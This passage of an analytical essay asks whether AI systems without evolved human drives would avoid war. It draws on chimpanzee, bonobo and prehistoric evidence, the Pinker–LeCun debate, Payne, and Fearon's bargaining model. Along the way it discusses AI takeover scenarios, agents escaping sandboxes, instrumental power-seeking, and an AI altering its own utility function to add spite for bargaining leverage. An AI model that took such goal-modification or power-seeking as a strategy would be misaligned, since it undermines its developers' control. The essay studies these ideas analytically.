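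By 2018 the chimpanzees had split into two groups, Western and Central. Over the next seven years the Western group attacked the Central group 24 times and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Another 14 Central males disappeared without having looked ill. The killing continued after the study's data ended, and Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (2026) put the toll at 28. The Western group was the smaller one, with 83 members to the Central group's 107 according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*, so total group size did not determine which group attacked.

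The killers in these attacks had eaten, groomed and patrolled with their victims for years, so a dislike of strangers can't explain the violence. It could explain the more usual chimpanzee killings, in which the victims are outsiders the killers barely know. Sandel and colleagues conclude, in a passage quoted in Salon's *Is war central to human nature?* (2026), that chimpanzees have a sense of group identity that goes beyond familiarity and can change as relationships do. The chimpanzees had no language, religion or ideology to tell the sides apart. Sandel suspects that such markers may also be secondary in human wars, and that broken personal ties matter more.

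The conclusion about chimpanzees is better supported than the one about people. Groups of chimpanzees can attack each other without flags or creeds, but that doesn't tell us how much these add to human conflict. The chimpanzees' behaviour also has a simpler possible explanation. They may attack any chimpanzee they no longer groom or travel with, which would not require a concept of a group.

Nobody knows why the community split. Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* lists several causes that Sandel has suggested: the community's large size, competition over food and mates, the deaths of six adults in 2014, a new alpha male in 2015, and an epidemic that killed 25 animals in 2017. The epidemic can't have started the process, since the clusters were already drawing apart. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The largest known group of wild chimpanzees splits up*,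 Miquel Llorente, a primatologist at the University of Girona, warns that the proposed causes rest on correlations. He suggests that the community may simply have outgrown its food supply.

Both Ngogo findings come from a single, unusually violent community. Liran Samuni, a zoologist who took no part in either study, told Live Science that Ngogo was among the communities most aggressive towards their neighbours even before it split.

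### Whether people caused the killing

The anthropologist Brian Ferguson (2011), in *Born to Live*, accepts that chimpanzees sometimes make war but denies that they are born inclined to it. He attributes their wars to competition for food, which people have made worse. His main example is Gombe in Tanzania, where a community split in the 1970s and the northern group wiped out the southern one. Researchers had been handing out bananas, and when they cut back, the northern chimpanzees had to wait for a weekly ration while the southerners got bananas whenever they turned up. Ferguson thinks this gave the northerners good reason to be hostile.

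He also argued that such killings were rare. In more than 200 years of combined observation at different sites, he counted 13 certain or very likely killings of adult males by other groups, nine of them in three short periods. He listed other disturbances besides feeding, including lost habitat, poachers' snares, diseases and tourism. He predicted that killings would increase as these disturbances worsened. His later book, *Chimpanzees, War, and History*, reviews every reported killing and again links the deaths of adults from other groups to human impact.

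Ngogo is a difficult case for him. Nobody ever fed the chimpanzees there, and Wood and colleagues describe the forest as relatively undisturbed, with no human settlement along the border of the chimpanzees' territory. In *The controversial origins of war and peace*, the anthropologist Luke Glowacki (2024) cites data from every long-term chimpanzee site, published by Michael Wilson and colleagues in 2014. The data show no relation between human impact and aggression.

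The two sides agree more than they seem to. In Scientific American's *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*, Wilson and colleagues point out that behavioural ecologists also explain chimpanzee violence by competition for resources. The two sides still disagree about how specialised the inherited tendency is. Ferguson asks why animals would evolve a temperament disposed to attack rather than the flexibility to do whatever worked best, be it violence, avoidance or tolerance. One possible answer is that trial and error is a bad way to learn about fights to the death. If an animal inherited a rule, such as attacking only when the odds are overwhelmingly in its favour, it might be more likely to survive than if it had to learn from experience.

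### Bonobos and gorillas

Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and until 2026 nobody had described a lethal attack between bonobo groups. Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026) then reported an odd case from the Kokolopori reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*. Four females and a male from one community chased and attacked a female from another. Fifteen minutes later, a young member of the attackers' community was carrying the victim's 52-day-old daughter. An adolescent male dropped the infant and dragged her along the ground. His mother then took her, held her and tried to nurse her, but the infant died the next day.

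This was coalitional aggression, but observers saw nobody attack the infant during the assault on her mother, and Gareta García and colleagues treat the infant's death as a by-product. This single case shows that bonobos can gang up on outsiders, which other fieldwork had already established. Glowacki cites a three-month study at another site, LuiKotale, in which 47% of 19 meetings between groups involved large-scale coalitionary aggression.

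In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) compared 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos in 22 zoo groups. They found no overall difference between the species in how often animals threatened, charged or hit members of their own group. Female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did. Aggression also varied widely between groups of the same species.

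Zoo groups never meet rivals, however, so these figures measure squabbles within groups, not war. Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues add, in *Environmental context matters for interpreting species differences in Pan aggression*, that food, rivals and room to roam help shape aggression in the wild, and that a comparison without them can hide evolved differences. Frequent everyday aggression also need not go with killing between groups. Male bonobos at Kokolopori were about three times as aggressive as male chimpanzees at Gombe, yet it is the chimpanzees that kill their neighbours.

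It is unclear why bonobos don't raid. They seem to compete less for food than chimpanzees do, the size of their traveling parties varies less, and their females form strong alliances that may keep males from banding together. If these are the reasons, bonobos would gain little from raiding and would seldom find a lone victim.

Mountain gorillas provide similar evidence. *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas* (Rosenbaum, Vecellio and Stoinski, 2016) describes three cases in which groups attacked outside males, much as chimpanzees do. Nobody had seen this until about a quarter of the population was living in large groups with three or more males. Gorillas presumably hadn't evolved a new instinct by then, so the change in their groups is the more likely cause. Food probably wasn't the motive, because mountain gorillas hold no territories and compete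 little for it. Rosenbaum and colleagues can see why adult males would defend females, but they find it harder to explain why juveniles joined in.

### The dispute over human prehistory

Anthropologists have argued for decades over whether people fought wars before they farmed. Glowacki sorts them into deep rooters, who think war has a long evolutionary history, and shallow rooters, who mostly date it to settled life and agriculture. He defines war as any lethal attack by a coalition from one group on members of another, so killing a single man in an ambush counts.

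Both camps have made claims that he rejects in his review. Some deep rooters hold that we inherited war from a chimpanzee-like ancestor, and some shallow rooters hold that we inherited peace from a bonobo-like one. The last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos lived six to nine million years ago, and nobody knows which of them it resembled, if any. Chimpanzees and bonobos developed their differences in 2.5 million years or less, so our own line has had ample time to change.

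The claim that nomadic hunter-gatherers had no war is also weak. A 1978 survey found that 90% of foraging societies had war more often than "rarely or never". Shallow rooters often cite a 2013 paper in Science by Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg, who searched ethnographies of 21 nomadic societies and found 148 killings, about a third of them between groups. Glowacki objects that they scored a society as having no war deaths whenever its ethnography did not report a specific one. The Yukaghir of Siberia therefore look peaceful in the 2013 data, although the same ethnography describes watchmen, raids on sleeping camps and captured girls.

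The shallow rooters are also right that war among foragers was small in scale and often intermittent, that some foragers lived in peace, and that war tends to intensify with hierarchy and with resources that one group can monopolise. But Glowacki points out that many of the peaceful groups, such as the Semai of Malaysia, lived beside stronger neighbours they feared, so they may be weak evidence about a world in which everyone foraged.

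Skeletons can't settle whether humans have an evolved psychology of war. Most African remains from the 200,000 years before farming are teeth or fragments, and perhaps one arrow wound in three or four marks the bone. The skeleton of a man killed in an ambush also looks the same as that of a man murdered at home. Clear signs of group violence appear late. At Jebel Sahaba in the Nile Valley, more than 13,000 years ago, 41 of 61 people had injuries. At Nataruk in Kenya, about 10,000 years ago, ten of 12 intact skeletons had lethal injuries.

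Glowacki looks further back, at 61 older skeletons that show some injury. He estimates that 20 to 30 of those injuries came from attacks between groups, if war caused the same share of violence then as among recent foragers. He calls this estimate extremely rough, but a worse problem is that it assumes ancient foragers fought as recent ones did, which is the point in dispute. Some of the injuries may also have been accidents.

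His broader case is stronger. Ethnographers have recorded at least occasional killing between groups nearly everywhere they have described foragers living among other foragers, and it would be surprising if those foragers' ancestors had never done it. He infers that selection probably produced psychological adaptations for war, such as biases towards one's own group. That inference is less secure, because people might have carried out occasional raids using intelligence and loyalties that evolved for other purposes.

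People were trading stone tools some 300,000 years ago, and from 50,000 years ago they exchanged eggshell beads across more than 3,000 kilometres of southern Africa. In *The evolution of peace*, Glowacki argues that cooperation between groups is that old but that lasting peace came later, within roughly the past 100,000 years, because it needed social institutions. The Andaman Islanders had one such institution, a ceremony for ending feuds. The visiting side acted out its anger, then both sides sat down and wept together, exchanged weapons and camped together for a few days. If Glowacki is right, lasting peace requires a way to end quarrels as well as an absence of hostility.

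### How easily people take sides

Psychologists can test a smaller part of the theory by measuring how readily people favour their own group. Henri Tajfel and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, told schoolboys in Bristol that they had been grouped by a trivial trait, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but actually grouped them at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two other anonymous boys, gaining nothing himself. The boys gave more to members of their own group, even though the groups differed only in their labels. This was the first minimal-group experiment, a design that researchers have since tried on AI agents.

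In some choices, a boy could give 19 points to an insider and 25 to an outsider, or 7 to the insider and 1 to the outsider. The boys' choices leaned some way towards the smaller amounts, which looks nastier than favouritism because it left their own side with less but put it ahead of the other.

Later work gives a milder picture. *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled 212 results from economic games. On average, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with insiders than with outsiders, a small to medium effect. The gap was 0.19 when one person divided money and 0.42 when each player's earnings depended on what the other did. People seem to favour insiders partly because they expect them to return the favour. The paper also found that the gap came from extra generosity to insiders, not from worse treatment of outsiders.

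In many of these games, a gift to an insider leaves less for an outsider, so experimenters can't tell kindness to one from malice to the other. To separate the two, they have to give people two ways of helping their own side, one that hurts the other side and one that doesn't. The psychologists Hirotaka Imada and Nobuhiro Mifune argue that people tend to favour insiders without choosing to harm outsiders.

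This counts against the idea that belonging to a group automatically produces hostility to outsiders. In the terms of Choi and Bowles's simulation, people readily show altruism towards their own group, but need something more to become hostile to others. However, the stakes in these games are small and nobody is under threat, so they provide little evidence about how groups behave when they compete for land. They also don't show where the favouritism comes from, because participants have already spent years in families, classrooms and teams.

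### What each reading predicts for a machine

If humans have a specific adaptation for war, they pass it on through genes, which AI systems lack. A program that learned only from reward, with no human examples, could not inherit it. The best evidence for such an adaptation is behaviour that no longer fits modern conditions, such as physically stronger men having more faith in political aggression. But this evidence is thin, and none of the ape fieldwork separates an inborn inclination from a learned one. The argument that AI systems will be peaceful is strongest if the evolutionary psychologists are right, because the more human war depends on inherited psychology, the more an AI system's different origin should matter.

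Any learner that can count allies, coordinate an attack and keep what it seizes could rediscover a *conditional strategy*, as long as it benefits from attacking. The comparison between apes fits this reading best, since killing appears where animals have partners, vulnerable victims and something to gain. If this reading is right, AI agents will attack under the same conditions and stop when those change, much as people in their position would. The strategy could still depend on a specialised mechanism, however. Tooby and Cosmides also expect fighters to watch the odds, so attacks that track the odds could come from an inherited rule or from general intelligence.

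If coalitional aggression is a *cultural practice*, people pass it on partly in writing, so a language model could learn from chronicles and epics whom to treat as an enemy and how to talk about honour. It would also learn about truces, trade and peacemaking. This reading predicts that a model's aggression will vary with the role and story in its prompt, even with the same payoffs, and that a system trained without human material will show no such aggression. Language-model agents learn from both human text and reward, so one agent could pick up coalitional aggression from both. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to vary the story and the payoffs one at a time.

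## The case that machines without our ancestry will be more peaceful

Pinker, Zador and LeCun assume that people inherited a wish to dominate from their primate ancestors. They argue that those who fear AI have mistaken this wish for part of intelligence.

### Intelligence and goals

Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, starts from the idea that the mind works by computation. On this view, beliefs are information, thinking is processing that information, and having a purpose means comparing the world with a goal and acting to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this in a very simple way, by comparing the room's temperature with a target and switching the heating on or off. A better thermostat would reach the target faster, but the owner would still choose the target. Pinker likewise defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and holds that the goal comes from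 elsewhere.

Pinker argued in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) that intelligence gives a conqueror the means but not the motive, so a machine could be intelligent without wanting to conquer. In humans, he argued, reasoning "comes bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because we evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. His argument challenges an analogy often drawn by people who fear AI. They reason that humans have domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or destroyed others, so a much cleverer machine would presumably do the same to us.

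In 2015 Pinker added that few prophets of doom imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocents or rule over anyone. His remark implies that if women are as clever as men but less inclined to conquest, the inclination can't come from cleverness.

Zador, a neuroscientist, and LeCun, a computer scientist, reach the same view from biology. In Scientific American, they compare intelligence to horns or claws, which help an animal survive but don't give it the urge to dominate. Natural selection favoured intelligence in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, and selection also built those goals into their nervous systems as instincts. AI systems didn't evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun describe intelligence and survival as "decoupled" in them. A machine's intelligence can therefore serve whatever goals people set.

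Zador and LeCun's best evidence comes from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are also intelligent, and the females don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that the pursuit of dominance correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

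The elephants are good evidence that intelligence and dominance don't always go together, since the two sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence. But natural selection produced the females too, and they differ from the males because winning fights brings a male more offspring. So what AI systems' own history rewarded may matter more than the fact that they didn't evolve biologically.

The comparison also concerns rank within a group, not attacks on other groups. Zador and LeCun offer close cooperation as the alternative to dominance, but Tooby and Cosmides think war depends on cooperation. Four of the five bonobos that attacked an outsider at Kokolopori were female.

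### A weak conclusion and a strong one

These arguments support the weak conclusion that intelligence alone does not produce a wish to dominate. Many people who worry about AI agree. Their *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But if so, intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish for peace either, and a very intelligent system could have warlike goals.

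The strong conclusion is that AI systems will in fact be peaceful. It needs at least five more premises:

- Nothing else gives AI systems the goals that natural selection gave humans.
- AI systems do not seek power as a means to their other goals.
- Developers find and correct dangerous behaviour before it does serious harm.
- AI systems can do little without human help.
- The people in charge of AI systems do not order them to fight.

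Heylighen defends the first premise by arguing that users select AI for usefulness, somewhat as breeders select tame animals. Pinker says little about the second premise. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that he had missed the argument, because a system might seek power only as a means to other goals.

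In 2015 he expected engineers to build in safeguards with the same common sense they apply to table saws and food processors. In 2019 he pointed out that deaths in industry, transport and the home had fallen by more than 95% from their early twentieth-century highs, as governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. He also thought it absurd to imagine an AI system brilliant enough to rewire brains yet unable to understand a simple request. In his view, working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence.

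That last argument is hard to reconcile with his own premise that goals are separate from intelligence, since a system could then understand what people want and still pursue other goals. The accident statistics are more convincing, but they come from products whose makers and users both wanted fewer injuries. An army wants its weapons to injure the enemy, so its engineers may respond to casualty figures by making the weapons deadlier.

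Learning from accidents also takes time, and Pinker expected developers to have it. In 2015 he called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reviews several of Pinker's later forecasts. In 2022, for example, language models couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, and Pinker doubted that larger models would fix such failures. GPT-4 could do the sum, and Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker could still be right about AI's motives even if he was wrong about its pace, but faster progress leaves developers less time to correct any bad motives they find.

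Pinker argued in 2019 that an AI system that sought power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless humans helped it get faster processors, electricity and robots. This dependence on people is a reason to doubt that AI could defeat humanity as a whole. It is a much weaker safeguard against a war between two AI systems, because rival governments or companies would each willingly supply one of them.

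Zador and LeCun themselves abandon the last premise. They think people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war under human command. Pinker considers only a lone villain, who would have to recruit brilliant accomplices, keep them all loyal and avoid detection. He is right that this is unlikely, but a government can recruit engineers openly and pay them. Without that premise, the remaining claim is that AI systems won't start wars on their own initiative.

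### What Pinker and LeCun argued in 2026

Both men still reject the idea of an AI takeover. In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, partly because such debates "engage the psychology of dominance". He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which a machine turns human bodies into paperclips, though he acknowledged in the letter's subtitle that AI's dangers are real.

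Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026) discusses *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI system covers the land with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone in 2030 because people have become an obstacle. Such a system needs no lust for domination, so the point about alpha males doesn't answer this scenario. According to a satirical summary, Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Pinker's essay also treats AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as insurance and proposes a list of safeguards. Pinker still discusses motives, too. The page for his episode of Shermer's podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), lists among its questions whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

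LeCun's conclusion hasn't changed, but he has been giving different reasons for it. In an interview reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun also discussed recent incidents of AI agents going rogue. He blamed them on leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments meant to contain such agents, according to *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026). At a press event in Seoul in October, he called an AI takeover science fiction. He argued that present AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, that progress comes gradually in one field after another, and that proper standards can make developing AI safer than building a jet (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

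Yann LeCun's older argument still circulates under his name. In November the Chinese channel Web3天空之城 (2026) posted a clip of him, *杨立昆：超级AI会夺权统治世界吗？*, with a headline to the effect that the smartest people often don't want to rule. The difference between the two sets of reasons matters because AI keeps improving. If AI systems become smart enough, the claim that they aren't will no longer hold, but the argument that they lack the relevant drives would still apply.

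### What would be missing from a war between machines

Pinker, Zador and LeCun wrote mainly about machines turning on people. Suppose instead that two AI systems control neighbouring territories, and that neither has any of the motives evolutionary psychologists ascribe to humans. Some causes of human war would then disappear, wholly or, more often, in part.

**Sexual competition.** Neither system could gain mates or offspring by winning. This would remove the motive for raids to capture women, and the reproductive gain that Tooby and Cosmides think made raiding worthwhile for men. Disputes over land and energy would remain. The Ngogo chimpanzees gained territory by killing their neighbours, and a machine that runs on electricity could also have a use for more land.

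**Anger.** The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Psychology of Strategy & Strategy, Evolution, and War* covers two books by Kenneth Payne, who studies war at King's College London. It describes his point that people become surer of their beliefs and decisions when they are angry. A leader who has just heard of an atrocity is therefore likely to be readier to fight and less inclined to check the report. A false report should be less dangerous when the agent receiving it feels no anger. A calm agent might still make threats, though, because it can see that they might win it better terms.

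**Revenge.** Feuds outlast the quarrels that start them because each killing gives the other side a reason to retaliate. Two systems that cared only about future gains could stop fighting as soon as stopping was better for both. They might still have a policy of retaliating to discourage further attacks, but that policy would give them no reason to keep hurting an opponent that was no longer a threat, unless they wanted to deter others.

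**Hunger for status.** Payne's main example is the Vietnam War. One American official estimated in a memo that avoiding humiliation made up 70% of the reason for escalating, and that keeping Vietnam out of Chinese hands and helping the South Vietnamese made up the other 30%. Payne argues that people treat an insult to their group as an insult to themselves, so leaders can confuse their country's standing with their own. By that official's estimate, leaders with no desire for esteem would have lacked most of the reason to escalate. Still, the estimate is one man's guess, and some fear of humiliation is practical. A government that backs down once may face more demands, which would concern even a machine without pride.

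People become overconfident when they have many allies around them, and a machine need not share this error. Payne adds two others, a general optimism about risky ventures and an exaggerated sense of control over events. Removing these errors could prevent wars that both sides expect to win, since at least one side must be wrong. It would not protect a weak neighbour or a local minority from an attacker who had judged the odds correctly.

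All of this assumes that the two systems lack these motives. If they have learned to imitate anger or pride from human writing, they might act as an angry or proud person would in the same circumstances. The argument also implies fewer feuds, wars over honour and wars begun in error, but it gives much less reason to expect an end to one-sided attacks for material gain.

### Payne's different inference

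In *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018), Payne agrees that AI departs radically from the biological basis of human intelligence. He expects it to make decisions about violence in ways that people are not used to, but he doesn't conclude that it will be peaceful.

Payne defines strategy as the purposeful use of violence for political ends, which is broad enough to include chimpanzees. He argues that the threat of war pushed early humans into larger groups, because the side with more fighters usually had the advantage, and that keeping track of more companions required a larger brain. People also became good at working out what others think and intend, which let them anticipate or deceive an enemy. In a review of *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, Shaffer (2019) notes that Payne finds the same psychology underneath strategy from ancient Greek infantry to nuclear weapons. New weapons changed what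 strategists could do, but people still made the decisions. AI can make decisions itself, so Payne considers it a greater change to strategy than nuclear weapons were.

Payne expects AI's largest effects to come from systems that serve human interests and, like Pinker, doesn't think the main danger is AI acting against humans. Even so, he predicts that AI will favour the attacker and speed up the first steps towards war. A further problem follows from his account, because our ability to guess what others intend presumably works best on minds like our own. A general who knows that the enemy fears humiliation can offer a way to retreat with dignity, but such an offer might mean nothing to a machine, and the general might have no idea what to offer instead.

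As protection, Payne proposes a hybrid of human and artificial intelligence, in which people supply the motives and rules of thumb that the machine lacks. This would put back some of the evolved human motivation that Pinker treats as the source of the danger.

The book is speculative, as Payne admits, and he wrote it well before his 2026 simulations with language models. T. Greer, who reviewed it in The Strategy Bridge, objects that Payne offers no testable hypotheses and mostly ignores the evidence against war as a major force in human evolution. Greer also cites research in which optimism about one's own abilities took different forms in East Asian and Western populations. If culture shapes such biases, a machine could acquire them without our ancestry, and might then be more like us than Payne expects. Payne's inference is still a useful check on the strong conclusion, because knowing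 that a strategist lacks human motives doesn't show what else might lead it to attack.

### The restraints that could disappear too

Human psychology also limits war. Coalitional psychology produces loyalty and cooperation as well as hostility, and people have ways of ending quarrels. The Andaman Islanders ended feuds by weeping together, which would be pointless between agents that felt nothing. Machines without this psychology could therefore have fewer reasons to stop fighting as well as fewer reasons to start.

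Honour, for example, can both drive war and restrain it. It helped to keep the United States in Vietnam, but Payne notes that when states fight for honour, display and attention to rules can become part of the strategy. Greer finds a similar pattern in military histories of the Greek city-states, medieval kings and the European empires of the eighteenth century. In the war between Athens and Sparta, Greek norms of honour shaped the first ten years but had little influence afterwards. An agent indifferent to honour would never fight over an insult, but it would also have no reason of its own to follow rules that put it at a disadvantage.

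People's reluctance to lose what they already have is another example. Payne uses it to explain Clausewitz's view that defence is stronger than attack, since soldiers will endure more to hold their own ground than to take someone else's. This reluctance makes commanders bolder when they try to recover lost territory, which can prolong a war. But it also discourages invasion, and a defender that weighed gains and losses equally might be easier to push back.

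Fear of death is probably the most important restraint. Human fighters need the assurances of a risk contract before they will take part, but a machine without a survival instinct would not. Zador and LeCun cite the lack of this instinct as a reason not to worry, and it does remove one motive for turning on humans. In a war between machines, though, it would also remove any reason to refuse a hopeless attack.

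The best reply is that many of these restraints exist to control problems that the same psychology creates. People need ceremonies of reconciliation because they bear grudges, and two agents without grudges could make peace without a ceremony. Loyalty is a poor restraint because it holds armies together as well as families. Whatever replaces these restraints in machines doesn't have to evolve. If people can choose a machine's goals, as Zador and LeCun believe, they can include a refusal to attack, which might be more reliable than a frightened soldier's judgement. The coin-flip experiment with Claude suggests that training can already do something like this.

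This reply works well for feuds and wars of honour, where the cause and the restraint would disappear together. It works less well for fights over land or energy, which can continue without human emotion and without the fear of dying that restrains people. Developers would have to deliberately build in a substitute for that fear, and a government preparing for war might prefer that they didn't. Human leaders have often had to force people to fight, but a leader with an army of obedient machines would not face soldiers who refuse.

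## The case that conflict needs no such drives

Machines with no anger or pride could still want the same land or energy. That alone would not make them fight, because war destroys part of what both sides have, and they could avoid the damage by agreeing beforehand to roughly the division they'd expect a war to produce. Human governments could do the same but often don't. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked how leaders who properly weigh the costs and risks of war could still end up fighting. His answer doesn't depend on any of the motives that evolutionary psychologists ascribe to people, so it could apply to machines too.

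### Why some deal is better than war

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they settle, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p and B takes everything otherwise. War costs A an amount c1 and B an amount c2, in the same units as the territory. The expected results of war are therefore:

- for A: p − c1
- for B: 1 − p − c2

A does better by settling than by fighting whenever its share is above p − c1, and B does better by settling whenever A's share is below p + c2. Both sides therefore prefer any division between these limits to war. This bargaining range has a width of c1 + c2, the total cost of the war.

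If A has a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, A can expect 0.5 from war and B can expect 0.3. Both sides are therefore better off with any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If A gets 0.6, for example, each side receives what it would have won on average and avoids losing 0.1 in the fighting.

Even when one side is much stronger, there is a range of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. If A's chance of winning were 0.95, B's expected payoff from fighting would be negative, so B should accept any division at all. Peace in this model can amount to surrender, and it protects the weaker side only from the fighting itself.

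Fearon needs a few assumptions for this result. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they don't know it. Neither side can like gambling with territory for its own sake, and the prize must be finely divisible. He also treats each state as a single actor, which leaves out rulers who benefit from wars while their subjects bear the harm. None of these assumptions seems far-fetched for a pair of AI systems, and a single program might fit the single-actor assumption better than a government does.

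### What gets in the way of a deal

Since both sides would do better with a deal than with a war, war happens only if something stops them from finding that deal or keeping to it. One obstacle is *private information*, which is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other doesn't. Suppose A doesn't know how much a war would cost B. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the cost is 0.3 and a 40% chance that it is 0.1. If A demands 0.7, B will give in either way. If A demands 0.9, B will give in if its cost is 0.3 and fight if it is 0.1. Demanding 0.9 gets A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is better than a certain 0.7, so A should demand 0.9 and accept a 40% risk of war.

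B could say that it would fight. But it would have the same reason to say so if it were bluffing, so A learns nothing from hearing it. To be believed, B must do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and doing so can bring war closer. Fearon finds this problem in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

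The two sides can also disagree about who would win. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan had better intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. It couldn't prove this to the Russians without revealing how it planned to win, which would have made the plan less effective.

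The sides may also be *unable to commit* to a deal. Suppose that striking first gives an advantage, so that A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.65, and B will refrain only if A gets no more than 0.55, so no division satisfies both. If A's chance in an open fight is still 0.6, both would rather settle on a 0.6 share for A than fight, but neither can trust the other not to attack first.

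A shift in power can have a similar effect. Suppose the territory yields 1 each year, each side values next year's yield at 90% of this year's, and A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year and stay there. If B fights now, losing 0.1 in the fighting, it can expect 3.9 in total. If it waits, A can offer it all of this year's yield, but from next year A will be strong enough to demand 0.91 every year, leaving B with a total of only about 1.8. A would promise to ask for less, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. B therefore attacks, even if it is sure that A never would, because it fears the peace terms it would face later.

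Whatever two states are disputing may itself strengthen the one that holds it. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland. The Finns refused, partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to commit to not doing so may have contributed to a war neither side wanted.

The prize may also be *indivisible*. Two candidates can't both be king of Spain, and a dispute over that throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon thinks this obstacle is less important than the others, because the side that gives way can usually receive money or some other concession. The sides can also hold a lottery for the prize, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate building contracts. But the loser has to accept the result, so a lottery can run into the commitment problem again.

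None of these examples involves anger or tribal loyalty. Two programs without feelings would face the same first-strike problem, and making them more intelligent would not by itself solve it.

### What hostility adds

Fearon mentions the possibility that states might enjoy fighting for its own sake but leaves it out of his model. Hostility is easy to add, though the following extension is only an illustration and not part of his paper. Suppose each side subtracts s times the other's payoff from its own. This is spite, and it corresponds to a welfare trade-off ratio of −s in Tooby and Cosmides's terms. A now prefers a settlement to war if:

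x − s(1 − x) > (p − c1) − s(1 − p − c2)

Rearranging this gives the smallest share that A will accept, and the same steps for B give the largest share that it will concede:

- A's minimum: p − (c1 − s × c2) / (1 + s)
- B's maximum: p + (c2 − s × c1) / (1 + s)

The width of the bargaining range is the difference between them:

(c1 + c2) × (1 − s) / (1 + s)

In the original example, the range is 0.2 wide without spite. At s = 0.5 it runs only from about 0.567 to 0.633, a width of about 0.067. At s = 1 it disappears, because each side then cares only about its standing relative to the other. War would take 0.1 from each side and leave the gap between them unchanged, so neither has any reason to avoid it.

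This supports part of the case that Pinker, Zador and LeCun make. Two systems without spite or a desire for status would have three times as much room for agreement as the pair with s = 0.5, and a mistake or a bluff would be less likely to eliminate it. But in the first-strike example there was no room for agreement even without spite, so two indifferent machines would still fight.

A fall in the cost of war also narrows the range. If machines did the fighting and each side's cost fell from 0.1 to 0.02, the range would be only 0.04 wide, even without spite. Two systems with no spite would then have less room for agreement than two spiteful ones facing a costly war. Armies of replaceable machines are therefore a reason for concern, whatever their motives.

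Spite can also benefit the side that has it. If A has s = 0.5 and B has no spite, the smallest share A will accept rises from 0.5 to about 0.567, while B will still concede up to 0.7, so A can expect better terms. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, credits Carl Shulman with the similar idea that an AI system might add a taste for retribution to its goals and show the change to its rivals, who would then believe that it would retaliate even at a loss. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, extend this idea to promises, bargaining and resistance to blackmail. None of this works unless other agents can see at least part of the system's goals.

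If both sides did this, however, they would be back to a range of 0.067. A system that began with no hostility could acquire some for sound strategic reasons, and its rivals could do the same until all of them were worse off. It is unclear how often this would happen. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton consider the reverse case in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, where developers make an AI system less spiteful and rivals then offer it worse deals. They expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know the system's preferences or may already have committed to a policy.

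### Which obstacles AI systems could remove

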